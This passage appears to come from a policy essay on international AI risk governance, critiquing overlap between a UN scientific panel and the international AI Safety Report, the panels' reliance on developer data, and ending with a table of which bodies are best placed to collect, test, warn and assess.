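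Duplication is a problem because the two groups are not fully independent, which is different from the concern critics usually raise. Their agreement would be reassuring if they had reached it separately. But Bengio leads both, at least two other UN panel members advised the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than two. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the panel as filling a gap that no other body addresses. This description is fair for the panel's wide membership and range of subjects, but less accurate for frontier risks, which the Safety Report already covers in more depth.

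The 2024 article describes a better division of labour, which the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford researchers had proposed. The UN would build agreement among governments on broad questions, while a smaller scientific group assessed extreme risks more often. The Safety Report could provide these more frequent assessments, and the UN panel could test its forecasts. The test would mean little unless panel members who hadn't worked on the Safety Report made their own estimates first.

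The last criticism, that these bodies see only public data, is correct and the most serious. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel warns about developers testing their own models, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Including people from industry doesn't solve this. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. They may know things that the panel can't use, and their presence gives critics a reason to doubt its independence. Tucker and colleagues also found that the report doesn't declare individual members' interests or say how much its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund) gave. Publishing both would take little effort.

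None of these bodies can do all the work alone, and some are much closer than others to being able to do their part. The table gives the best candidate for each task at the end of 2026.

| Task | Body best placed | Why | Power it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | The EU's AI Office | It can already demand documents from American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe | A right to regular records on models used only inside a company, and a general right to pass data to other governments |
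| Testing | The International Network of testing institutes | Its members have run joint tests and agreed on basic methods | Access to closed models before release, and any way to make Chinese institutes take part |
| Warning | The governments of the countries where the developer and the victim are based, through direct contacts such as the US-China channel | They can reach both companies within hours | A duty on every developer to report incidents and near misses, and an agreed notification threshold |
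| Assessing | The UN panel, using forecasts from the Safety Report's writers | It has members from every region and a regular audience of governments | A right to see non-public information |
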